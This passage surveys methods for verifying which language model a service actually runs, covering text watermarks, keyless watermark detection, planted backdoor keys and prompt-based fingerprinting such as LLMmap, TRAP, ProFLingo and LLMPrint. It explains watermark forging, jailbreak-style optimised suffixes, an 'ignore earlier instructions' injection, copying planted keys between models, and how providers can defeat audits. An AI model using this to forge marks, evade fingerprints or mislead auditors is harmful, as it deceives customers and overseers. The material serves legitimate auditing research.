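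Suppose there are two rounds, the values are 0 or 1, and the four candidates are "warm", "cold", "warm" and "mild". In the first round "warm" has a 0 while "cold" and "mild" have a 1, so both copies of "warm" lose. In the second round "cold" has a 0 and "mild" has a 1, so the software writes "mild". The detector recomputes the values for each token in the text and checks whether there are more 1s than chance would produce.

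The tournament favours different tokens under different keys. As *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) explains, these effects cancel out when averaged over fresh random keys, leaving the model's original probabilities. But under one fixed key and the same preceding tokens, the probabilities change. Both the detector and the methods for finding a watermark without the key rely on this change.

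SynthID-Text has its own Bayesian detector. *TextSeal* (2026) compares a newer watermark with SynthID-Text but instead uses a z-score of the same form as the one above, noting that a false positive in a legal setting can amount to a wrongful accusation.

Google announced in May 2024 that it would automatically watermark text from Gemini's app and website, according to Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024). It later released the method as open-source software. The Decoder reports Google DeepMind's claim that the watermark works on as few as three sentences, though it is weaker in edited text. It is unclear whether Google also marks the text it sells through its API.

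The public has no comparable way to check text for the mark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* explains how users can upload an image, video or audio clip and ask whether Google's AI made it, but offers no such check for text. PPC Land reports that Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, but Google's published totals don't include text.

### One mark for several models

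Neither method ties the mark to a particular model. The software needs a list of token probabilities and a key, and any model can supply the probabilities. *WaterJudge* (2024) presents this as an advantage, since developers whose models share a tokenizer could agree on one watermark and use one detector for all of them.

Watermarking has a serious drawback for an auditor. Cai and colleagues argue that watermarks serve the provider and are not meant to let users verify a model's identity, partly because the same watermark may cover several models. If a company marks its large and small models with the same key, text from the small one passes the test for the large one. Separate keys would help only if the provider, which runs the decoding software, used them honestly.

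Someone without the key may also be able to forge a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which attackers learned to imitate a watermark by studying marked text. A dishonest reseller could in principle add a forged mark to text from an unrelated model.

A watermark can make an honest host look dishonest. If the host adds a watermark to a model and the auditor's own copy has none, the two versions will choose words with different probabilities. The equality test may flag the host even though it is running the right weights.

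Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide text-generating AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form, with exceptions such as tools that only assist with standard editing. A company that builds on another company's model can rely on the model provider's marking. The mark has to show that the text is AI-generated but need not name the model.

### Training the watermark into one domain

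A company that hosts an open-weight model uses its own decoding software, so it can leave the watermark out. Some researchers have therefore trained models to favour the green tokens, so that the mark appears under ordinary decoding. Gloaguen and colleagues were the first to confine such a watermark to one domain, French-language text.

They start with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as the teacher and the other, the student, learns from it. On French text, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities after a green-list boost. On other text, it learns to match the teacher's original probabilities. Training minimises

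$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t} \text{KL}\left(\tilde{p}_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\right) + \lambda \sum_{t}\sum_{v} \max\left(p_{\theta}(v \mid x'_{<t}) - p_{\theta_0}(v \mid x'_{<t}),\, 0\right)$$

Here $x$ is a French text, $x'$ is a text from outside the domain, and $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The student's probabilities are $p_\theta$, the teacher's are $p_{\theta_0}$, and the teacher's after the boost are $\tilde{p}_{\theta_0}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The second sum adds up every increase in a token's probability over the teacher's. Because probabilities sum to one, it is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second sum.

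To check a suspicious service, the owner sends it 1,000 French prompts, joins the answers into one text and computes a z-score. At up to 200 tokens per answer, this costs about 20 cents at GPT-5 prices. The large number of tokens makes the test very sensitive. With $g = 0.25$ and 200,000 tokens, a green share of 25.5% gives a $z$ of about 5.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Average benchmark scores hardly changed, but scores on a French benchmark fell by one to three percentage points. The researchers then altered the marked models in several ways and ran the test five times in each case:

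| Change to the model | Cases | Mark detected |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on two general question-and-answer datasets and one of maths problems | 18 | 18 |
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 6 | 6 |
| Pruning (setting 20% or 50% of the weights to zero) | 12 | 12 |
| Finetuning on French conversations | 6 | 6 |

The last row is the hardest case because the new training data covers the same domain that carries the mark. This training weakened the signal in each answer, but 1,000 answers together were enough to detect it. The test also detected the mark when a system prompt instructed the model to reply in English, and when a paraphrasing model designed to remove green-list watermarks rewrote the answers.

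However, Gloaguen and colleagues note that a domain with predictable text needs more queries, and their method did much worse in a later test in mathematics. *The Shape of Ownership* reports that the mark took hold in only one of three models when they were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but in all three with a different set of maths problems. Even then, the test failed on Llama 3.2 3B under seven of 19 altered conditions, including a temperature of 0.4. On Qwen2.5 3B, the mark survived only one of four rounds of further finetuning.

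The perfect results for French do not carry over to every domain, probably largely because mathematical answers leave the model few choices of wording. The new test also used LoRA to plant the mark, which may have weakened it.

### Marking how an answer concludes

*The Shape of Ownership* proposes PROSE, a method that marks the structure of a sentence and leaves the choice of words free. The owner picks a domain, such as mathematics, and writes four private templates for the final sentence of an answer. Each template specifies how the parts of the sentence relate to each other. In one maths template, a calculation leads to a numerical result, with a phrase such as "the result comes to". The sentence fits the template whether the calculation comes before or after the result.

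A larger model then answers 500 questions from the domain, ending each answer with a sentence that should follow one of the templates. Software converts that sentence into a graph of its meaning and discards the answer if the graph is too different from the template. The owner finetunes the model on these 500 answers and 500 ordinary ones.

To test a service, the owner asks 100 new questions from the domain, and a language model judges whether each final sentence fits a template. The number of matches needed for a positive result is

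$$\tau = \left\lceil M p_0 + \sqrt{\frac{M}{2} \ln \frac{1}{\alpha}} \right\rceil$$

where $M$ is the number of questions, $p_0$ is an upper limit on how often an unmarked model matches by chance, and $\alpha$ is the accepted false alarm rate. Three unmarked models produced no matches in 100 maths answers each. Even with no matches, the true rate could be as high as 2.95% at 95% confidence, so the researchers used that figure for $p_0$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the threshold comes to 22 matches out of 100.

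The researchers tested PROSE on two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They changed the temperature, decoding method and system prompt, quantized and pruned the models, and paraphrased or translated the text. PROSE passed in all 57 conditions, 19 for each model. In a separate test on the smallest Qwen model, the mark was still detectable after finetuning on each of four datasets.

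The threshold is less reliable in the second domain, medical diagnosis. The unmarked models matched a template in 6, 7 and 10 of 100 answers, so the limit of 2.95% was too low. Applying the same formula to the model with 10 matches would raise the threshold to about 35 matches. The main result still holds, because the marked models usually produced more than 90 matches, but an owner would have to recalibrate the test for each new domain.

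PROSE also carried over to other models through distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The researchers trained a student model on 1,000 answers from the marked Qwen model. The student didn't pick up the mark when none of the questions were about maths, but when 50 were, 57 of its 100 test answers matched a template. With larger shares of maths questions, the number settled at around 90. None of the five other fingerprints tested, including the domain watermark and several kinds of planted key, carried over to the student.

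This result is useful to an owner who suspects that a competitor has copied a model's abilities, but it also means that an auditor could get a positive test from a different model that learned from the claimed one. Neither mark can show that a copy is unaltered, and planted keys can't either.

### Detecting a watermark without the key

A user without the key can find out whether a service uses a watermark. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents Water-Probe, a method that relies on the same key always favouring the same tokens. In the green-list watermark, the preceding tokens determine which list applies, so a user can hold the list constant by telling the model to write a fixed string, such as "abcd", before its answer.

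Suppose a prompt asks for a country with a large population. When the string "abcd" precedes the answer, the service says "India" 60% of the time and "China" 30%, but with a different string it says "India" 35% and "China" 55%. The user then tries both strings with a second prompt that normally produces nearly the same mix of answers. If the same shift towards "China" appears, the string is probably affecting the choice of words, as it would under a watermark. Without a watermark, most of the difference would be random noise, which would not match between the two prompts.

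Water-Probe repeats this for several prompts and strings. It ranks the possible answers by how often each one appears and calculates how the ranks change from one string to another. It then measures how similar the changes are across prompts. The average similarity $\bar{S}$ should be near zero without a watermark and clearly positive with one. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar{S} - 0.1}{\sigma}$$

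where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over repeated runs. The 0.1 allows for the possibility that the string itself influences the answer slightly in an unmarked model. Liu and colleagues treat a $z$ above 4 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

Some watermarks go through a fixed list of keys in order, starting at a random point for each reply, so a fixed string doesn't help. Water-Probe instead prompts the model to begin each reply with a few random words, such as a letter, a number and an animal. Replies that begin with the same words usually started at the same point in the list, so the user can group replies by their opening words and compare the groups.

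The researchers tried both versions on nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and eight watermarks, using 10,000 samples. The table gives the average similarity:

| Type of watermark | Fixed string | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Six watermarks that depend on the preceding tokens | 0.37 to 0.85 | 0.25 to 0.81 |
| Two watermarks with a list of keys | 0.03 | 0.42 and 0.73 |

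The fixed string worked reliably with as few as 1,000 samples, while the random words needed at least 10,000. Some of the watermarks in the second row leave the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over keys, as SynthID-Text does, but Water-Probe still detected them.

The earlier tests by Gloaguen and colleagues also identify the type of watermark, and they work without control over temperature. For the green-list type, the user asks the model to complete a sentence with a random fruit from a list. The sentence ends in a repeated digit, and the user checks whether the choice of fruit depends on that digit but not on how the sentence began. For watermarks with a list of keys, the test looks for repeated replies. If a service has $K$ possible starting points, the expected number of different replies to $n$ identical requests is

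$$R(n) = K\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n\right)$$

A watermarked model with 256 starting points produces only about 251 different replies to 1,000 requests, whereas an unmarked model would produce close to 1,000 if the replies are long enough. The most expensive of the tests cost less than $3 at GPT-4o prices. In 2024 the researchers ran them on the APIs of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark. Those models are now old, so the result is only weak evidence about current services.

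A provider can make its watermark harder to find by choosing at random between several keys, including pairs whose effects cancel out, as Liu and colleagues propose. With two such keys, the test using a fixed string no longer revealed the watermark. With eight, the test using random words gave a similarity of only 0.16, compared with 0.34 for a single key. But the watermark survived paraphrasing less well when several keys were used. A watermark confined to one domain is also hard to find. Gloaguen and colleagues, for example, could detect their French-only watermark from outside only by asking in French.

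Water-Probe reveals neither the key nor the model behind the watermark. If a reseller and the owner's official service both show signs of a green-list watermark, the reseller may be passing requests on honestly or sending them to a cheaper model from the same company that carries the same mark. But if only the official service shows a watermark, the reseller is probably getting its text from somewhere else or altering it on the way.

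## Asking questions that different models answer differently

Crafted prompts, unlike planted keys and watermarks, don't require anyone to change the model or the way it picks words. The simplest is "what model are you?"

Models' answers about their own identity are unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that named the wrong model or maker. OpenChat 3.5 answered that it was ChatGPT, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B answered that it came from DeepMind. Developers often train models on text written by other models, usually OpenAI's, and the new model learns to give the other model's name as its own. Models that get their origin right usually give only a family name. Of the models tested, only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version.

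Knowing a model's family doesn't help a customer who suspects they are getting a small Llama instead of a large one. When Cai and colleagues asked models directly about their size or numerical precision, fewer than 5% of the attempts succeeded. The models often refused to answer or made up a figure.

A provider can also use a system prompt to dictate how a model identifies itself. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) got GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo to present themselves as Anthropic's Claude this way. Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama. This mostly worked, but some replies contradicted the instruction, including one that named Mistral AI rather than Meta as the model's developer.

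A false answer can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini identifies itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers "Phi", so asking which model it is distinguishes the two.

### Two aims for a question

Pasquini and colleagues built on this idea with LLMmap, a tool for security testers who want to know which model runs behind an application. It sends the application eight fixed questions and passes the replies to a small classifier, which identifies the model.

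A good question should draw different answers from different models. Let $\text{LLM}_v(q)$ be the reply of model version $v$ to question $q$, and let $d$ measure how far apart two replies are. The best question by this standard has the largest average distance over pairs of versions:

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\left[d\big(\text{LLM}_v(q),\, \text{LLM}_{v'}(q)\big)\right]$$

The same model should also keep giving similar answers whatever the provider puts around it. Let $s$ stand for a configuration, meaning a system prompt, sampling settings and any additional software, such as a tool that adds retrieved documents to the prompt. By this second standard, the best question has the smallest average distance between one version's replies under different configurations:

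$$q^* = \arg\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[d\big(s(\text{LLM}_v(q)),\, s'(\text{LLM}_v(q))\big)\right]$$

A useful question needs answers that are stable for each model and differ between models. Nearly every model gives the same answer to "what is 2 + 2?" under any system prompt, so the answer is stable but doesn't help identify the model. A request for a short story gets a different reply from each model, but also a different reply each time from the same model.

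The researchers used a greedy search rather than solving these formulas directly. They collected about 50 candidate questions, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT. At each step, they selected the question that most improved the accuracy of a classifier trained on the replies. A question that is weak by itself can still be selected if it distinguishes two models that the other selected questions do not.

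The search settled on these eight, which the researchers rank by how well each works alone:

| Question | Type | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who created you? | Identity | Yes |
| How to build a bomb | Harmful request | No |
| What is the size of your training dataset? | Facts about the model | No |
| Is climate change a pressing global issue, true or false? | Controversial topic | No |
| What's your data cutoff date? | Facts about the model | No |
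| What LLM are you exactly? | Identity | Yes |
| A greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish | Malformed input | No |
| Is 9/11 real? | Controversial topic | Yes |

The questions about training data distinguish models because models tend to give made-up answers that differ from one model to the next. The harmful request also helps tell them apart because nearly all models refuse it, each in different words, and a system prompt rarely changes the refusal. The mixed greeting tests which language the model replies in.

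"With injection" means that the question comes with an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. This counteracts the provider's system prompt. It raised accuracy by 4% for the question about who created the model, but made little difference for harmful requests, which models refuse anyway.

### From replies to a model's name

To train the classifier, Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications built on 42 model versions. For each version they drew 75 configurations, with different system prompts and temperatures between 0 and 1, and recorded the replies to all eight questions. An existing embedding model turns each question and its reply into lists of numbers. A neural network with about 8 million parameters then combines the eight pairs and picks one of the 42 versions.

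In tests with system prompts that had not appeared in training, the classifier was right 95.35% of the time on average. Accuracy reached about 90% with the first three questions and levelled off after eight. The classifier could also distinguish two versions of Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they can process at once.

LLMmap's main weakness was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it identified correctly in only about 85% of cases. Most of its errors confused the model with Smaug, a version finetuned by Abacus AI. An auditor who flagged a service whenever LLMmap returned a name other than the advertised one would wrongly flag about one in seven honest hosts of Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

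This classifier always returns one of 42 model names, even when the service runs a model that isn't on its list. The most recent closed models on the list are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it cannot identify the newer closed models that customers pay for today.

The researchers therefore built a second version that can handle new models. They trained the same network contrastively, showing it two sets of replies at a time. Training pushes the network's outputs closer together if both sets came from the same model, and further apart if they came from different ones. The trained network turns a set of replies into a signature of 384 numbers. To add a new model, a user asks it the eight questions under several configurations and stores the average signature, without retraining the network. To identify a service, the user finds the stored signature most similar to the service's own.

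This flexibility reduces accuracy somewhat. The second version identified 91% of cases correctly when the model had been part of its training. When the researchers left each model out of training in turn and stored only its signature, accuracy fell to 81%. It was about as accurate on ten further models, and most of its mistakes there were mixing up related models. A separate classifier judged whether a model was missing from the database and was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

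A provider who knows the questions can interfere with the test. The researchers simulated a service that replaced any reply containing a model's name, its maker's name or a typical refusal. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Accuracy recovered to about its earlier level when they replaced the identity questions and harmful requests with other types of question. Even 30 randomly chosen everyday instructions, such as "recommend a movie for me", gave 90% accuracy with a classifier trained on the replies. A provider therefore can't defeat the approach just by blocking odd questions, although the auditor has to ask more questions.

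### Altered models

LLMmap's signature can change little even when a model has been altered in an important way. Pasquini and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five finetuned versions of it. The signature changed most for a version trained on medical data, partly because that version now named OpenAI as its maker. It changed least for a version whose developers had removed the model's refusals of harmful requests, which is the version an auditor concerned with safety would most want to detect.

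Owners instead want to trace an altered model back to its parent. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) reproduced LLMmap for this task. For each of 22 altered models, including chat versions, specialised versions and quantized copies, they ranked about 19 possible parents by how closely their signatures matched the altered model's. The true parent came first in 5 of the 22 cases and among the top three in 11. Random ranking would put it first in about one case, so the signatures carry some information about descent, but not enough to rely on.

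The low score is consistent with the 95%. In 13 of the 22 cases, the alteration was instruction or chat tuning, which changes the behaviour that LLMmap's questions bring out. The candidates also included base models not yet trained to act as assistants and close relatives of the true parent.

Zeng and colleagues compared LLMmap with their own method, which ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases. Their method compares how the probabilities of four answer options shift when a multiple-choice question is reworded, so it cannot work with a service that returns only text. Its accuracy also depends somewhat on the number of questions, since it found all 22 parents with 25 questions but only 20 with 30.

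### Forcing a chosen number

Software can search for a string that makes a reference model give an answer chosen in advance. The string is usually a jumble of words and fragments. The technique comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The search requires access to the weights of the reference model only, and the tester then sends the finished prompts to the suspect service like any other query.

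Gubri and colleagues first tried a plain request for four random digits, which they sent 10,000 times. Three different models always replied "1234", so the reply did not distinguish them. Llama-2-13B-chat always replied "4529" with its default system prompt, but "2341" with one about Shakespeare.

They then added an optimised suffix to the request. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $y^*$ a reply containing a target number such as 314, the search looks for

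$$\max_{s}\; \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid x \,\|\, s)$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model and $\|$ joins two texts. In early attempts, the search found suffixes that gave the number away, for instance in Roman numerals or in French. Any model might have copied the answer from those, so the researchers banned digits and number words from the suffix.

A model unaffected by the suffix should give a different number. If it picked three digits at random, it would give the target number about once in 1,000 tries. With a single query, TRAP's reported false positive rate was below 0.2%, which is consistent with that estimate, and it recognised the reference model over 95% of the time. Gubri and colleagues report that the method still works after minor changes to the model, though a later comparison was much less favourable.

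### Forcing a wrong answer

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, look for a prefix that makes a model answer an easy question wrongly, for instance by replying that the sun rises in the north. The search minimises

$$\sum_{h \in H} -\log P_{\text{ref}}\big(t \mid h[r \,\|\, q]\big)$$

over the prefix $r$, where $q$ is the question with a brief instruction to answer simply, and $t$ is the chosen wrong answer. A template $h$ is the fixed text that a service places around the user's message. The tester does not know which template the suspect service uses, so the search covers two of them at once.

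The prefix must not lead other models to the wrong answer, so the search uses only fragments of words and excludes the answer's keyword. The filter is imperfect. A published prefix for the sunrise question contains "norte", Spanish for north.

The researchers made 50 such prompts for each of two models, Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B-v0.1. Each prompt took about an hour and a half on one GPU. They then counted how many of the 50 drew the intended wrong answer from other models:

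| Model tested | Llama-2-7b prompts | Mistral-7B-v0.1 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model itself | 100% | 100% |
| Eight finetuned versions | 12% to 58% | 14% to 32% |
| Eight unrelated models | 0% to 4% | 0% to 2% |
| A separately trained relative | 10% (Llama-2-13b) | 70% (Mistral-7B-v0.2) |

A threshold of 10% separates all the finetuned models from all the unrelated ones, but Jin and colleagues call it arbitrary and chose it after seeing the results. It also fails for related models. They say Mistral-7B-v0.2 is not a finetuned version of v0.1, but it scored more than twice as high as any model that is. They argue that only the original owner could train such a similar model, so an owner looking for thieves can ignore this case. It still matters to an auditor, because the owner's next release is a plausible substitute for the claimed model.

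The success rate falls quickly under finetuning, which is useful for checking whether a model is unaltered. Finetuning Llama-2-7b on only 40 examples lowered the rate from 100% to 72%. The lowest rate the researchers saw, after finetuning on up to 240,000 examples, was 24%. An owner would accept either rate as evidence that a model was derived from theirs. An auditor could instead require a rate close to 100%, if a trusted copy reaches it under the same template and settings.

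### Forcing a slight preference

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present LLMPrint in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. The method asks for a random word and adds a suffix that makes two particular words, such as "cat" and "dog", almost equally likely. It then checks which of the two the suspect model is more likely to give, rather than forcing a complete answer, and repeats this for 300 pairs of words.

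Let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the scores the reference model gives to the two words as its first token, before it converts scores into probabilities. The search for a suffix minimises $L_u + \beta L_r$, where

$$L_u = -\log \sigma(z^+ - z^-) + \alpha\,|z^+ - z^-|$$

$$L_r = \max\Big(0,\; \log \sum_{k \text{ other}} e^{z_k} - z^+\Big)$$

and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$. The first term of $L_u$ rewards a preference for the first word, and the second penalises a large gap. The reasoning is that many models might share a strong preference, but the way a near-tie falls is peculiar to one model. $L_r$ keeps the first word's score above the combined weight of all other words, so that the pair stays in contention after the model changes.

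At the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, $L_u$ is smallest when the two scores are exactly equal. The search therefore pulls the pair towards a tie, and the researchers record which word the reference model actually prefers in each case. A suspect model's score is the share of the 300 preferences it has in common with the reference model. It counts as a descendant if this score reaches

$$\tau = \mu + 1.64\,\sigma_0$$

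where $\mu$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of 13 unrelated models. If such scores follow a normal distribution, about 5% of unrelated models would pass.

If the service returns token probabilities, one query per pair is enough. If it returns only text, the tester sends each of the 300 prompts 100 times and counts the words, for a total of 30,000 queries.

The researchers tried the method on five base models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They collected 463 finetuned and 230 quantized models from Hugging Face and tested whether LLMPrint could match each to its base:

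| Access to the suspect model | Finetuned versions recognised | Quantized versions recognised | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 90% to 97% | 88% to 96% | 0.6% |
| Text only | 87% to 96% | 81% to 98% | 1.5% |

The ranges cover the five base models. Two larger models, with 14 and about 20 billion parameters, gave similar results. Comparing two words was essential. When the researchers built prompts around a single target word, the test misidentified 86% of unrelated models as descendants of Llama 3 8B.

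These rates are good for an owner, but they mean that most quantized copies would also pass an auditor's test, just as they do with planted keys. A stricter threshold might catch them, since models derived from the base disagreed with it on 40% of the pairs on average. But near-ties are hard to judge from text alone. If an unaltered model prefers "cat" to "dog" by 52% to 48%, "dog" will still come out ahead in about 31% of samples of 100 replies that each contain one of the two words. An auditor would have to measure how often a trusted copy disagrees with itself before treating any disagreement as evidence of a change.

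### The methods on the same altered models

Hu and colleagues also ran TRAP and LLMmap on the altered models, using text only. Each cell gives the share of true descendants recognised, followed by the share of other models wrongly accepted:

| Altered models | TRAP | LLMmap | LLMPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, finetuned | 60% / 50% | 79% / 8% | 94% / 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, quantized | 79% / 59% | 33% / 56% | 83% / 0% |
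| Mistral 7B, finetuned | 65% / 57% | 75% / 4% | 89% / 0% |
| Mistral 7B, quantized | 70% / 63% | 58% / 27% | 98% / 1% |

LLMPrint does best by a wide margin, but its inventors ran the comparison, and some of the other figures are odd. An unrelated model should produce TRAP's three-digit target about once in 1,000 tries, so a false positive rate of 50% or more suggests that the rerun used a much looser rule for a match than the original study. Hu and colleagues attribute the rate to the fragility of a fixed reply, but that would cause TRAP to miss descendants rather than match unrelated models.

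The LLMmap figures for quantized Llama 3 are worse than guessing. The database held five base models, so a random choice would name Llama 3 in 20% of cases, regardless of which model was being tested. LLMmap named it more often for copies of other models than for copies of Llama 3. Quantization alone is an unlikely cause, at least at 8 bits, because Cai and colleagues' classifiers could not tell an 8-bit model's text from the original model's. The quantized files may have run with different prompt templates or software. The table is therefore good evidence that LLMPrint works on altered models, but weaker evidence of how badly the older methods fail.

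### Questions or optimised prompts

Readable questions work on closed models because the tester needs only the model's replies. Pasquini and colleagues included six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in LLMmap without any access to their weights. The main work is collecting labelled samples. Their training set has 25,200 replies, from asking eight questions of each of 42 models in 75 configurations, and a user has to add a signature for every new release. An auditor can use the method to check resold services, as in the worked audit below.

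Building optimised prompts requires the reference model's weights, but not samples from dozens of models. An outsider can therefore build them for an open-weight model, but only the owner can for a closed one. The 300 prompts for Llama 3 8B took about 60 GPU-hours to build.

The prompts also look unusual, so a provider could try to filter them out. Hu and colleagues tested a filter that blocks any prompt whose wording a small language model finds less probable than 99.9% of ordinary exam questions. It stopped 19% of their prompts, and the rest were enough to recognise 92% of the finetuned versions of Llama 3 from text alone. A provider willing to block more ordinary prompts by mistake could set a stricter filter. The prompts also have to stay secret. When the researchers gave a simulated attacker the prompts and word pairs, the attacker used finetuning to stop LLMPrint from recognising any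 of the copies it had identified before.

An auditor checking a provider that hosts open-weight models can build such prompts once and keep them private. For a closed model, the auditor has to choose between readable questions and short-answer probes, whose answers the auditor compares statistically with those from the official endpoint.

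## Which steps need control over the model

Miao and colleagues object that active fingerprinting is no use to an outside auditor, because it relies on the model owner's cooperation and an auditor cannot add it afterwards. This objection applies to planted keys and watermarks, but an auditor can still use crafted prompts.

Adding a watermark or a backdoor key requires control over the copy of the model that answers queries, but not always the owner's cooperation. A company that hosts Meta's Llama can watermark its output without asking Meta. Anyone who downloads Llama can plant a key in their own copy, but that doesn't change the copy the host serves. Timing also matters less to a party that has control, because a host can switch on a watermark at any time, and an owner can plant a key in a finished model and replace the one in service.

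The table shows what each step requires and who controls it when an owner serves its own closed model, when a host serves published weights, and when a reseller forwards requests for a closed model.

| Step | What it requires | Owner serves its own model | Host serves published weights | Reseller forwards requests | Can an outside auditor do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a key or train in a watermark | Weights of the copy that answers | Owner | Owner before publication, host afterwards | Owner | No |
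| Watermark text during generation | Decoding software | Owner | Host | Owner | No |
| Test for a particular key or watermark | Secret key | Owner | Whoever added the mark | Owner | Only if the holder shares the key |
| Compare answers to readable questions | Trusted reference replies | Owner; outsiders have only earlier replies | Anyone who can run the weights | Anyone with an account at the official service | Yes, with a trusted reference |
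| Optimise prompts | Reference weights | Owner | Anyone who can run the weights | Owner | Only for published weights |
| Get prompt and reply through unaltered | Path between auditor and model | Owner | Host | Reseller and owner | No |

The objection holds for planted keys and watermarks. An outsider cannot change the served weights or the decoding software, and without the secret key can at most discover that some watermark is present. Ristea and Mavroudis reach a similar conclusion about companies that serve their own models, writing that no party has the privileged access such marks require. The company does have that access, but it is the party being audited.

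### The same mark in another model

This causes a further problem when the owner runs the service. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who tests a model through a private API before release and later wants to know whether the public service runs the same model. Suppose the owner planted a key before the evaluation and gave the auditor the secret prompts, and the public service now gives the right replies. How much this proves depends on how likely the owner's other models are to give them:

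$$\frac{P(\text{evaluated} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{evaluated})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{evaluated})}{P(\text{other})}$$

In the earlier example based on the method of Russinovich and colleagues, an unrelated model had about a 7 in a million chance of matching three or more questions out of ten. If the evaluated model always passes, a pass multiplies the odds that it is the deployed model by about 140,000. But that calculation assumes that nobody planted the key in the other model. If the owner planted it in both, both models pass and the auditor can't use the result to tell which one is deployed.

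Copying a key takes little work. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fingerprint Vector*, plant a key in a base model and subtract the original weights $\theta$ from the marked weights $\theta_{\text{marked}}$. They then add the difference to the weights $\theta'$ of another model derived from the same base:

$$\theta'_{\text{marked}} = \theta' + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{marked}} - \theta)$$

The constant $\lambda$, normally 1, sets the strength of the mark. The second model needs no further training. The researchers wanted companies to be able to protect many specialised models with one finetuning run. They copied two kinds of planted key into eight descendants of Llama 2 7B. Keys built from tokens that were rare in the model's training data worked every time, while the keys from Instructional Fingerprinting had success rates of 62.5% to 100%.

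In five other model families, every copied key worked. An auditor who relied on the key would have approved one of the recipients, an "abliterated" DeepSeek model, meaning one modified to remove its refusals.

An owner can cause this problem without meaning to deceive anyone, because a company that wants to trace stolen models has good reason to put the same keys in all its models. The auditor could ask for a separate key for each model and try each key on the owner's other public models. A match would show that the key is not specific to one model. If none matched, the same key could still be in an unreleased model or in one the owner marks later.

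A missing reply is more informative. If the evaluated model always gave the secret reply and the service no longer does, something has changed, though perhaps only the system prompt.

### What crafted prompts require

Fingerprinting with crafted prompts doesn't require control over the deployed model. Pasquini and colleagues state that LLMmap, unlike the two planted-key methods they compare it with, assumes no influence over the model's training or deployment. It also needs no access to the model's weights, and it treats the system prompt and sampling settings as unknown. Optimised prompts do require weights, but only those of a reference copy.

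The auditor needs a trusted source of replies for comparison. Besides the local copies and official services described earlier, Cai and colleagues allow a provider the auditor trusts.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare a suspect service with the official one on obscure factual questions. They assume that the official service applies the settings the auditor requests. In their main experiments, they collected the reference replies through OpenRouter, fixing the provider and disabling automatic rerouting. The comparison therefore depended on both OpenRouter and the providers being honest.

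A poor reference can cause a test to fail an honest reseller or to pass one that should fail. If the official service adds search results to the prompt and a reseller offers the model without them, the reseller may fail even though it is honest. If both send requests to the same cheaper model instead of the advertised one, the reseller passes.

When the model's owner is also the provider, an auditor with access before release can save the model's replies during the evaluation and compare later replies with them without the owner's help. The owner could still tune a different model to reproduce the old answers to questions it expects. Ristea and Mavroudis concede that no set of test questions can defeat a provider who has optimised against it, and they suggest keeping some questions private and replacing them over time.

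### Changes to the prompt or reply

A provider can add hidden instructions, override the requested settings, or filter the reply. Fang and colleagues therefore have the auditor request the same settings from both services but do not assume that the suspect service applies them.

Such changes can make the right model fail an audit. Miao and colleagues made four moderate changes to DeepSeek Flash's instructions, such as asking for answers in lowercase or in JSON, a structured data format. The model stayed the same, but their audit flagged it at least 99% of the time. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't show that the provider has swapped the model. A customer who paid for the model without hidden instructions may still have grounds to complain.

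An auditor can choose questions whose answers stay much the same when the system prompt changes, as Pasquini and colleagues did for LLMmap. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes the test less sensitive to real changes in the model. As described earlier, LLMmap's signature changed little when developers removed a model's refusals.

Filters can also remove the evidence. If a service blocks a test question and returns a standard refusal, the auditor learns about the filter but not the model behind it.

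### Routing that depends on the prompt

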